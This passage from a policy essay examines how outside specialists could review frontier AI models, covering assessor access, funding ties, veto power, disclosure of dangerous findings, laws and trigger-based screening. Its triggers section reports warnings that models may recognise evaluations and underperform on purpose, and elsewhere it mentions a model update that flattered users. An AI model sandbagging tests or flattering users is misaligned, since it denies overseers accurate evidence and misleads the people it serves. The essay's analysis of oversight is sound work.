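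OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use an agreed process to get statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would see the tools and models most important for judging key safety claims.

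The critics are right that the agreements fall short of "employee-like access", since ordinary employees are not limited to a list of approved colleagues. OpenAI's defence is stronger if the agreements are a first step, and Transluce expects broader access in 2027. The requests OpenAI refuses in the meantime will be useful evidence of whether it intends to broaden access.

More access would not be enough without people and time to use it. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A cryptographer may learn more from a month with ten relevant pages than from a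 week with a developer's entire archive.

### Specialists from other fields

The published plans for the four assessments do not include a cryptographer, psychologist or economist. The assessments mainly cover what models do against their developers' wishes, whereas a dual-use specialist asks what a person could do with a model that works as requested. Transluce comes closest to psychology because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation. But it could find the tests well designed without knowing whether the manipulation they measure resembles what happens to real victims.

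OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes separate testing by outside experts, which OpenAI could combine with these assessments. A psychologist might join Transluce for a few days to examine the manipulation tests, using access that Transluce has already negotiated. That would be easier to arrange than embedding a separate team for every profession, although OpenAI would have to approve the psychologist.

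### Pay and personal ties

Assessors paid by a developer could lose their next contract if they write a harsh report. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work because it considers it urgent, but says money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation, and in August it announced that funders had committed about $71 million over the previous six months.

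An unpaid assessor still needs the developer's cooperation. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of their employees, and some of its staff and collaborators have close personal relationships with them. Goodfire's position is complicated by OpenAI's reported interest in buying it. According to a report that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly refused.

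Such ties are hard to avoid in a small profession. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. Specialists from other fields could be more independent, because a professor who studies fraud or ciphers may never have worked with an AI company. That independence will shrink if companies fund more research in those fields, as they did with Fish and colleagues' work on pricing.

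### From advice to a veto

A reviewer who only gives advice can speak freely and quickly, and the developer remains clearly responsible for the decision. Advice suits early conversations about what to test, when the specialist has little evidence. But managers can ignore it without explaining why.

A duty to reply would make specialists' concerns harder to ignore. The developer would have to answer each serious concern in writing by a deadline, saying what it will change or why it disagrees. A board could read the exchange even if the details were too dangerous to publish. Replying would take little work, and specialists would learn whether anyone had understood them. A determined company could still politely refuse to change anything, so the duty works best if the reader of the reply has some power over the person who wrote it.

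OpenAI has part of such an arrangement. Transluce can take disputes over its working conditions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors of the restructured company to consider only its mission when they decide on safety and security. A director is therefore not supposed to dismiss a warning because a delay would cost money, but doesn't have to agree with the warning.

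A reviewer can approve a release on the condition that the developer does certain things first. An economist might accept a model for general use but not for setting prices until it passes a market simulation. Conditions can reduce a specific danger without withholding the whole model. They need a second check, though, because a promised fix may not work. The institute could not test GPT-5.5's final safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

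A veto is the strongest power a reviewer can have. Shevlane and colleagues come close to proposing one when they suggest that an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run. Critics quoted by CNBC compare the present system to letting drug companies sell medicines without clearance. The main argument for a veto is that a developer gains from release while other people bear much of the harm. A veto also gives the developer a reason to listen to the reviewer early, because it will eventually need the reviewer's consent.

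The main argument against a veto is that specialists make mistakes. The forecasters who expected language models to help novices in the laboratory might have vetoed a model for that reason, but the trial didn't find that benefit. The problem grows with the number of fields that have a veto. Suppose specialists from five fields review each model, each wrongly objects to one in ten harmless models, and their mistakes are unrelated. If any of them can block a release, they will block about 41% of harmless models (1 − 0.9⁵).

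Requiring two of the five to object would reduce this to about 8%. But a psychologist usually can't judge a claim about a cipher, so a real weakness might draw only one objection. It would be better to ask a second cryptographer. If a block requires two specialists in the same field to agree, and their mistakes are also unrelated, the five pairs will wrongly block about 5% of harmless models. But they will miss more real dangers. If each cryptographer would recognise a particular danger 80% of the time, both will recognise it only 64% of the time.

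A temporary hold avoids some of this trade-off. A single specialist could pause a release long enough to get a second opinion, and a board or regulator would then decide and give written reasons. A company could later withdraw this power if it had created it by contract, so a power set in law would be more dependable. Stanford's review has a similar hold because the grant programme pays researchers only after the panel has finished.

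The power would also have to cover more than release, because a veto over the public launch would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

### What to do with a dangerous finding

An assessor who finds a dangerous ability has to tell people who can reduce the harm but not people who might cause it. The developer usually needs to know first, because it can restrict the model. Others may also have to act, such as the maintainers of a faulty program or a bank whose fraud checks no longer work. The route Transluce describes for raising concerns ends with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can't fix other organisations' systems.

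A government coordinator could take on this part of the job. Developers, assessors and independent researchers would report dangerous model abilities to one office. Its staff would ask specialists to check each report, then send the relevant part to those who could protect the public. The staff could also notice when two companies reported the same ability, and warn defenders that they had less time to prepare.

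Under this arrangement, a central collection of dangerous findings would be worth stealing, and an intelligence agency that ran the office would have the same mixed motives as the NSA. The coordinator should therefore keep the full method only when defenders need it, and an official outside the intelligence agencies should decide how long to keep a finding secret. Developers would also need some assurance that a prompt report would not automatically lead to punishment, or they might avoid looking for dangerous findings.

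The arrangement works less well for fraud and psychological harm. If a model becomes good at keeping victims in a romance scam, no single maintainer can fix the flaw. The coordinator might warn banks about a new pattern of payments and give consumer groups a description of the scam that omits the most effective wording. A clinician could check that the warning would help victims rather than just frighten them.

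RAND's 2025 working paper on information disclosure in biosecurity offers a framework and guidelines for this kind of decision in biology. Its al-Qaeda example is a reminder that a report can give someone an idea as well as a method. For an AI model, a useful first step is to separate the parts of a finding:

- The public may need to know that a danger exists and which products to avoid.
- Defenders may need to know how well an attack works and what it requires.
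- The few people who repair the model or the affected system may need the prompts and the full method.

A specialist can judge how much each part of a release would help an attacker and how much defenders would lose without it. She should also say when to review a decision to withhold a part, because secrecy has little value once the method is public elsewhere.

Assessors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that sees their test questions can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, in a pilot with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tried an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". DeepMind's researchers expect this to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments. It could also let a specialist with classified knowledge test a commercial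 model without revealing it.

### What laws and standards require

Legal duties to use outside assessors are new, and most of them are limited.

| Rule | Status | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits required from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries |
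| California's two laws | Signed in September 2026 | One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other a state registry of AI auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill introduced in July 2026 | Provides for independent verification organisations |
| European Union's AI Act | Law, but only a recommendation on this point | Large developers should engage outside evaluators |
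| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard for evaluators | Evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest |

NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations. Audits under the Illinois law don't begin until 2028, and they check a company's compliance rather than evaluate its models. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised without asking whether those were the right tests, so a company could pass even if nobody with knowledge of ciphers or fraud had taken part.

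Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that the government license independent verification organisations, private groups that would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue may start "rubber-stamping". Licences would help only if the government also checked the evaluators' work, because otherwise a developer could choose the most lenient licensed group.

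OpenAI and Anthropic supported the California laws, although OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement. Their support makes the laws easier to carry out, but it is also a reason to examine how much the laws will demand. California can also use lawsuits, which are a blunter means of enforcement. In November 2026 its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce evidence that it would not show a voluntary assessor, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

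A law could specify, among other conditions, how much time evaluators get. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had four days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and reduced the scope of its tests. Outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says developers can almost dictate terms because they "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

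A law could deal with expertise in a similar way. For each danger a developer claims to have ruled out, the law could require the auditor to name someone who examined the evidence and who knows the field and how it can be misused. The auditor would also have to disclose what the developer withheld from that person. A general list of approved professions would be easier to write, but a company could satisfy it by hiring an economist without giving her access to any price data.

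## Fitting review to fast model development

The independent body that will review high-risk biology for the US Government aims to make each recommendation within 90 days. An AI model seldom stays the best for that long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into an index of ability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn took first place on the index. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and only two models led for more than 90 days.

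A reviewer who started on the day of a model's release and took the full 90 days would therefore usually report on a model that another had already overtaken. A lead can end after seven weeks even though companies often work on a model for many months, because they work on several at once and a higher-scoring release from any company ends the lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before its release, which would have left time for two 90-day reviews.

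The length of a lead is also an imperfect measure of how often reviewers are needed. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so some leads arguably lasted longer than it recorded. Models that never lead can need review too. Claude Fable 5 missed first place by 0.29 points in June 2026, yet Anthropic considered its biology abilities worth restricting.

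One developer's launch dates are a better guide to how often reviewers would have to start again. The table uses the launch dates for Opus, one of Anthropic's lines of large models, from the company's *Release notes* (2026).

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Days since the previous Opus model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
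| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |

Across all its model lines, Anthropic launched models on twelve dates, on average 25 days apart, from 5 February to the release of the pair that CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reported on 9 November. A 90-day review that began when Opus 4.7 came out would have ended on 15 July, after three more launches. The gaps between launches don't measure development time, since Anthropic was probably working on Opus 5.5 before it released Opus 5. But they mean that a review with a 90-day deadline has to begin well before launch, when the model is still changing.

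### Why a shorter deadline is not enough

A biologist's proposal stays much the same while a committee reads it, but developers keep adjusting a model during review, and these adjustments can interact. Each change in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they made the model flatter users. A reviewer who assessed the changes one at a time might have missed the problem and approved them all.

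**New tools.** A model can also become more useful to a criminal without any further training. On 19 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company introduced a tool that lets a model work in a web browser, where it can fill in forms, manage tabs and, if the customer allows it, upload files. The tool worked with five models that Anthropic had launched between May and July. A fraud investigator who reviewed one of them in June might have considered only what it could write. By late August, it could also have opened accounts for the swindler. (Customers could already let Claude control a computer through an earlier test version, so the change was smaller than it looks.)

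Earlier that month, Anthropic had begun letting customers pair an agent with an "advisor", a model at least as capable that the agent can consult mid-task. Reviewing only the weaker model would tell reviewers little about how the pair behaves. In November the company started a trial in which users link their bank and investment accounts to Claude and ask it about their money. Any tendency to flatter users matters more when they are asking whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant.

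Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field of AI evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations. Many of them specialise in cybersecurity, biology or model behaviour. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, pointed out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also do the work. That would help most in psychology and economics, where universities have plenty of specialists, but professors with classes to teach can't always set aside a week at short notice.

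Specialists sometimes disagree about the same answer. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer with three days for review doesn't have time to discuss such cases at a meeting, as a committee with three months could, so it needs to decide in advance how to handle them. For instance, it could keep the model restricted until a third specialist has reviewed the case.

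Developers have to vet specialists before they know which model or problem they will need them for. Outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, which would be far too short if a developer needed a month to check a cryptographer's background and set her up with a secure computer. She would also need government clearance to see classified evidence.

A specialist's report remains true of the version she tested, but users move to newer ones. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after releasing it. Reassuring findings go out of date fastest. Fluri and colleagues tested Claude models on code-breaking schemes with known attacks, and the best model of 2026 broke more than four times as many as one from the previous autumn. Anyone still relying on the older result would have badly underestimated the newer model.

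A test remains useful after its results go out of date. Fish and colleagues designed their simulated market for GPT-4 and could run it again on GPT-5.2. A developer that pays an economist to build such a market can rerun it on every later model and bring her back only when the prices change or she thinks of a better test.

### How much expert time a first screen saves

Suppose a developer produces 20 checkpoints a month that are worth testing and wants a specialist from each of five fields to spend ten hours on every checkpoint. That makes 100 reviews and 1,000 hours of work a month, or 12,000 hours a year. Members of OpenAI's outside testing network can give as little as five hours a year, and at that rate the developer would need 2,400 of them.

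Now suppose that an automated screen examines every case first and passes 10% to the specialists. Their work falls to 100 hours a month, or 20 in each field, which a professor could fit around another job. If two of the 100 cases are concerning and the screen misses a fifth of them, it misses 0.4 a month, or about one every two and a half months. The specialists also spend most of their time on false alarms, because on average fewer than two of the ten cases they receive are concerning.

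These numbers are illustrative, but *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a guide to testing models that sort research papers, gives error rates from a real task. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 screened papers for a literature review. It found 47 of the 55 relevant papers, missing 14.5%, and wrongly kept 50 of the 237 irrelevant ones. The last row of the table applies those rates to the 100 monthly cases.

| Arrangement | Expert hours a month | Concerning cases missed by the screen |
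|---|---|---|
| Specialists review everything | 1,000 | No screen |
| The screen passes 10% and misses a fifth of concerning cases | 100 | One every 2.5 months |
| The same screen, with two specialists on each case and a third on a quarter of them | 225 | One every 2.5 months |
| A screen with GPT-3.5's error rates | 224 | One every 3.4 months |

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so a screen that uses a newer model may do better. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) tests newer models from OpenAI and Google on the same kind of work. It compares how much they miss with how much reading they save, and checks whether each model gives the same answers on repeated runs. A developer would want all three measurements before relying on a screen for checkpoints.

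Whether one miss every two and a half months is tolerable depends on the cause. Successive checkpoints from the same training run tend to have similar abilities, so the screen gets several chances to detect each ability. If it misses a fifth of concerning cases by chance, the probability that it misses an ability in three checkpoints in a row is less than 1%. But if the screen has no test for that ability, it will miss it every time.

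Checking a random sample of the rejected cases is a poor way to find such blind spots when the danger is rare. If specialists reviewed five of the 90 rejected cases each month, they would spend 50 hours a month and find a missed case about once every 45 months. Planting known cases would be more efficient. Developers could train a few small models to have a particular dangerous ability, mix them in with the real checkpoints and count how many the screen catches. They would need to protect those models from theft.

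### A screen of 52,000 biology papers

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage screen for research papers. They collected 52,713 English-language papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post their work before a journal reviews it. They used only the titles and abstracts.

1. A program searched for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and terms from official policies. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.
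2. The researchers took the 1,000 most recent of these and had GPT-4.1 score each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work makes a pathogen more harmful or helps it infect new species.
3. They repeated the scoring three times with the criteria in a different order and averaged the results.
4. They flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. There were 232, or 23.2% of the 1,000.

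If GPT-4.1 flagged the remaining keyword matches at the same rate, it would flag about 550 papers in total, or 1% of the original collection. A specialist who spent an hour on each would need 550 hours instead of more than 52,000. The saving is much bigger than in the checkpoint example.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their screen "lacks large-scale human validation", so nobody knows what it missed. Until biosecurity specialists grade a large sample, it's also impossible to say how many of the 232 flagged papers deserve concern. The researchers don't claim that those papers are dangerous. One is a study of how a bat coronavirus might spread to people, and that knowledge is useful for preventing outbreaks.

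They did run two comparisons without experts, scoring 500 random papers that the keyword search had rejected and 500 from a website that mostly covers other sciences. Both groups averaged close to zero, while the keyword matches averaged 1.16. So the screen can distinguish research on dangerous pathogens from other biology, which is easier than distinguishing dangerous pathogen research from useful pathogen research. The sample is also too small to rule out many misses. Even if none of the 500 rejected papers was concerning, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or about 300 of the roughly 50,000 papers the search rejected.

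GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent between runs. Its agreement with itself ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It was least consistent about ways to make or acquire a dangerous agent, where a mistake could matter a great deal. An open model from OpenAI gave the keyword matches an average of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average, so the choice of screening model could greatly affect a specialist's workload.

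Sharma and colleagues suggest, among other uses, that laboratory-safety committees could use the scores to decide what to review first, which is safer than letting the screen reject papers. An AI developer could rank checkpoints the same way, so that specialists start with the most worrying and work down the list for as long as they have time. A low score would then delay a review but not necessarily prevent it.

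Screening a checkpoint is harder than screening a paper because a checkpoint doesn't come with an abstract describing what the scientists did. Screeners have to ask it questions or set it tasks, and can detect only the abilities that these bring out.

### Calling specialists when a score rises

A developer can also agree in advance to bring in a specialist only if a model reaches a certain test score. This fits how large companies already work. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, developers typically assess a model's dangerous abilities first and its safeguards second, and outside evaluators can help at either stage.

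The US government adopted a trigger of this kind in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials will develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order does not create a compulsory licence. CGTN (2026) reported that an early draft allowed up to 90 days and that technology companies wanted 14.

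Thirty days include about 21 working days, far more than the four SecureBio had with Astra. But 30 days is the maximum, and it applies to the government.

Anthropic's launches were 25 days apart on average, so a 30-day review of every model would usually have begun before the previous review finished. A trigger would let reviewers skip small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 unless those models scored unexpectedly well.

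A trigger catches only the dangers it tests for. The classified tests cover cyber abilities, and agencies must also create an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to share information about vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at keeping a scam victim talking would stay below the threshold. Developers can add triggers for other fields, but only for dangers someone has already thought of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so no score could have stopped the update.

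Small improvements can also add up unnoticed. Suppose a review is triggered when a model gets 10% more fraudulent messages past a bank's filter than the previous version did. Ten updates that each raise the number by 4% would never trigger a review, although together they would raise it by 48%. The developer should therefore compare each model with the last version that a specialist reviewed.

A model might also recognise the test and behave differently. NPR reported that OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. If a model performs below its ability, its score may never reach the trigger. Specialists should therefore occasionally examine a model that scored low, particularly if it did unexpectedly well at related tasks.

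The best evidence that triggers lead to action comes from biology, where developers' thresholds have already affected who can use their models. It is much harder to show that triggers catch most of the dangers they should, because nobody counts the abilities that fell below a threshold or outside the tests.

### Reviewing the plan

Specialists could review the training plan before the run and return only if the run departs from it. Life-science committees do something similar, although they also check each project at least once a year. For a two-month run, five specialists spending 30 hours each on the plan would take 150 hours in total. Over the same two months, reviewing only the screened cases would take 200 hours, and fully reviewing every checkpoint would take 2,000.

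No plan can list every ability the model will gain, but it can say what the developer will do if it finds an unlisted one. A useful plan would say which tests staff will run at which checkpoints, and which results will require them to consult a specialist again. It should cover the model's access to tools as well as its training. For example, it could let staff connect the model to a code editor but require them to talk to the fraud specialist again before giving it access to a browser or bank accounts.

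The plan could also set when specialists return, even if nothing has gone wrong. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Deep Ganguli of Anthropic suggested at a 2024 workshop that developers need outside input when they create training data, train the model, evaluate it and study its effects after release. He meant input from the public and other affected groups, but the same four stages would suit specialists, since four planned meetings are easier to arrange than 40 checkpoint reviews.

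The main weakness of plan review is that it depends on people noticing when they have left the plan. In the life sciences, a researcher has to stop and ask for another review when the risk of her work increases. An engineer who makes dozens of small changes a week may not recognise the one that increases the risk, or may think the approved plan already permits it. A list of changes that always require a call to a reviewer, such as new kinds of data or a new tool, would leave less to individual judgement.

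Evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. The new US system for biology is too recent to have a track record. In Stanford's review of AI research proposals, researchers accepted questions about their plans and sometimes changed them, but the study of the review didn't measure whether the finished projects were safer. Plan review is probably most reliable for specialised biological models, because their builders often know from the start what the models will be used for.

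### Specialists on call

A trigger or a plan is of little use if the specialist takes three weeks to answer. A standing panel avoids much of this delay because its members have already signed contracts, passed security checks and learned to use the developer's systems. OpenAI's testing network does part of this. In November 2026, members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group gave a prompt outside opinion on Anthropic's research on lattices, a result that might otherwise have caused alarm. This is a single case, and they were assessing a published finding rather than an unfinished model.

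A panel that is just big enough for the average month will often be too small. In the checkpoint example, each field gets two cases a month on average. If each of the 20 checkpoints independently has a one in ten chance of reaching a given field's specialists, that field will get four or more cases in about 13% of months. With five fields, at least one will get that many in about half of months. Cases would probably arrive in clusters, since similar checkpoints tend to raise the same alarm. A specialist could then deal with several of them together, though.

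Each field therefore needs more people than the average workload would require, and they will sometimes have nothing to do. Developers could split the cost by sharing a panel, which would be especially helpful in small fields. But a cryptographer who sees two rival companies' unreleased models in the same month would learn a lot that each company wants to hide from the other. The companies would need to agree on what she can tell each of them if she finds the same dangerous ability in both models.

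Specialists on call also see only the problems that someone thinks to bring them. Panel members should have some paid hours each month to explore whatever they like, and a few members should be replaced every year so that the same people don't keep looking in the same places.

### Pausing until someone answers

The other remedies reduce the amount of expert work or the wait before it starts. A pause instead keeps the model from advancing while the specialist works. Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to check Claude's attack on weakened AES, and no panel or screen would have made that work much quicker.

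The developer can respond to each alarm with the sequence from the signature-scheme example, restricting access at once, getting a specialist's preliminary view, ideally within a day, and pausing training only if the danger is probably real and could grow. If the danger comes from a tool, the developer can withhold the tool and continue training. Stopping everything at each alarm would be unworkable. If each of the ten cases that reach the specialists every month halted training for two days, and the halts didn't overlap, the developer would lose 20 days a month, mostly to false alarms.

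Even a justified pause gives competitors time to catch up. Two weeks is more than a quarter of the typical seven-week lead on Epoch AI's index, so managers will be tempted to wait for more evidence before they stop. They are more likely to keep to a pause if they agreed to its conditions before the run began and if rival companies have accepted similar ones.

Companies can survive an interruption of this length. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching them, and restored it on 1 July. It launched Claude Sonnet 5 the day before access returned, so withdrawing two of its strongest models for 19 days did not stop the rest of its work. The suspension does not show how well specialists would use such a break, and it could not undo what people had done with the models in the first three days. A pause before launch would have prevented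 that early use, but someone would have had to raise the alarm before the models were released.
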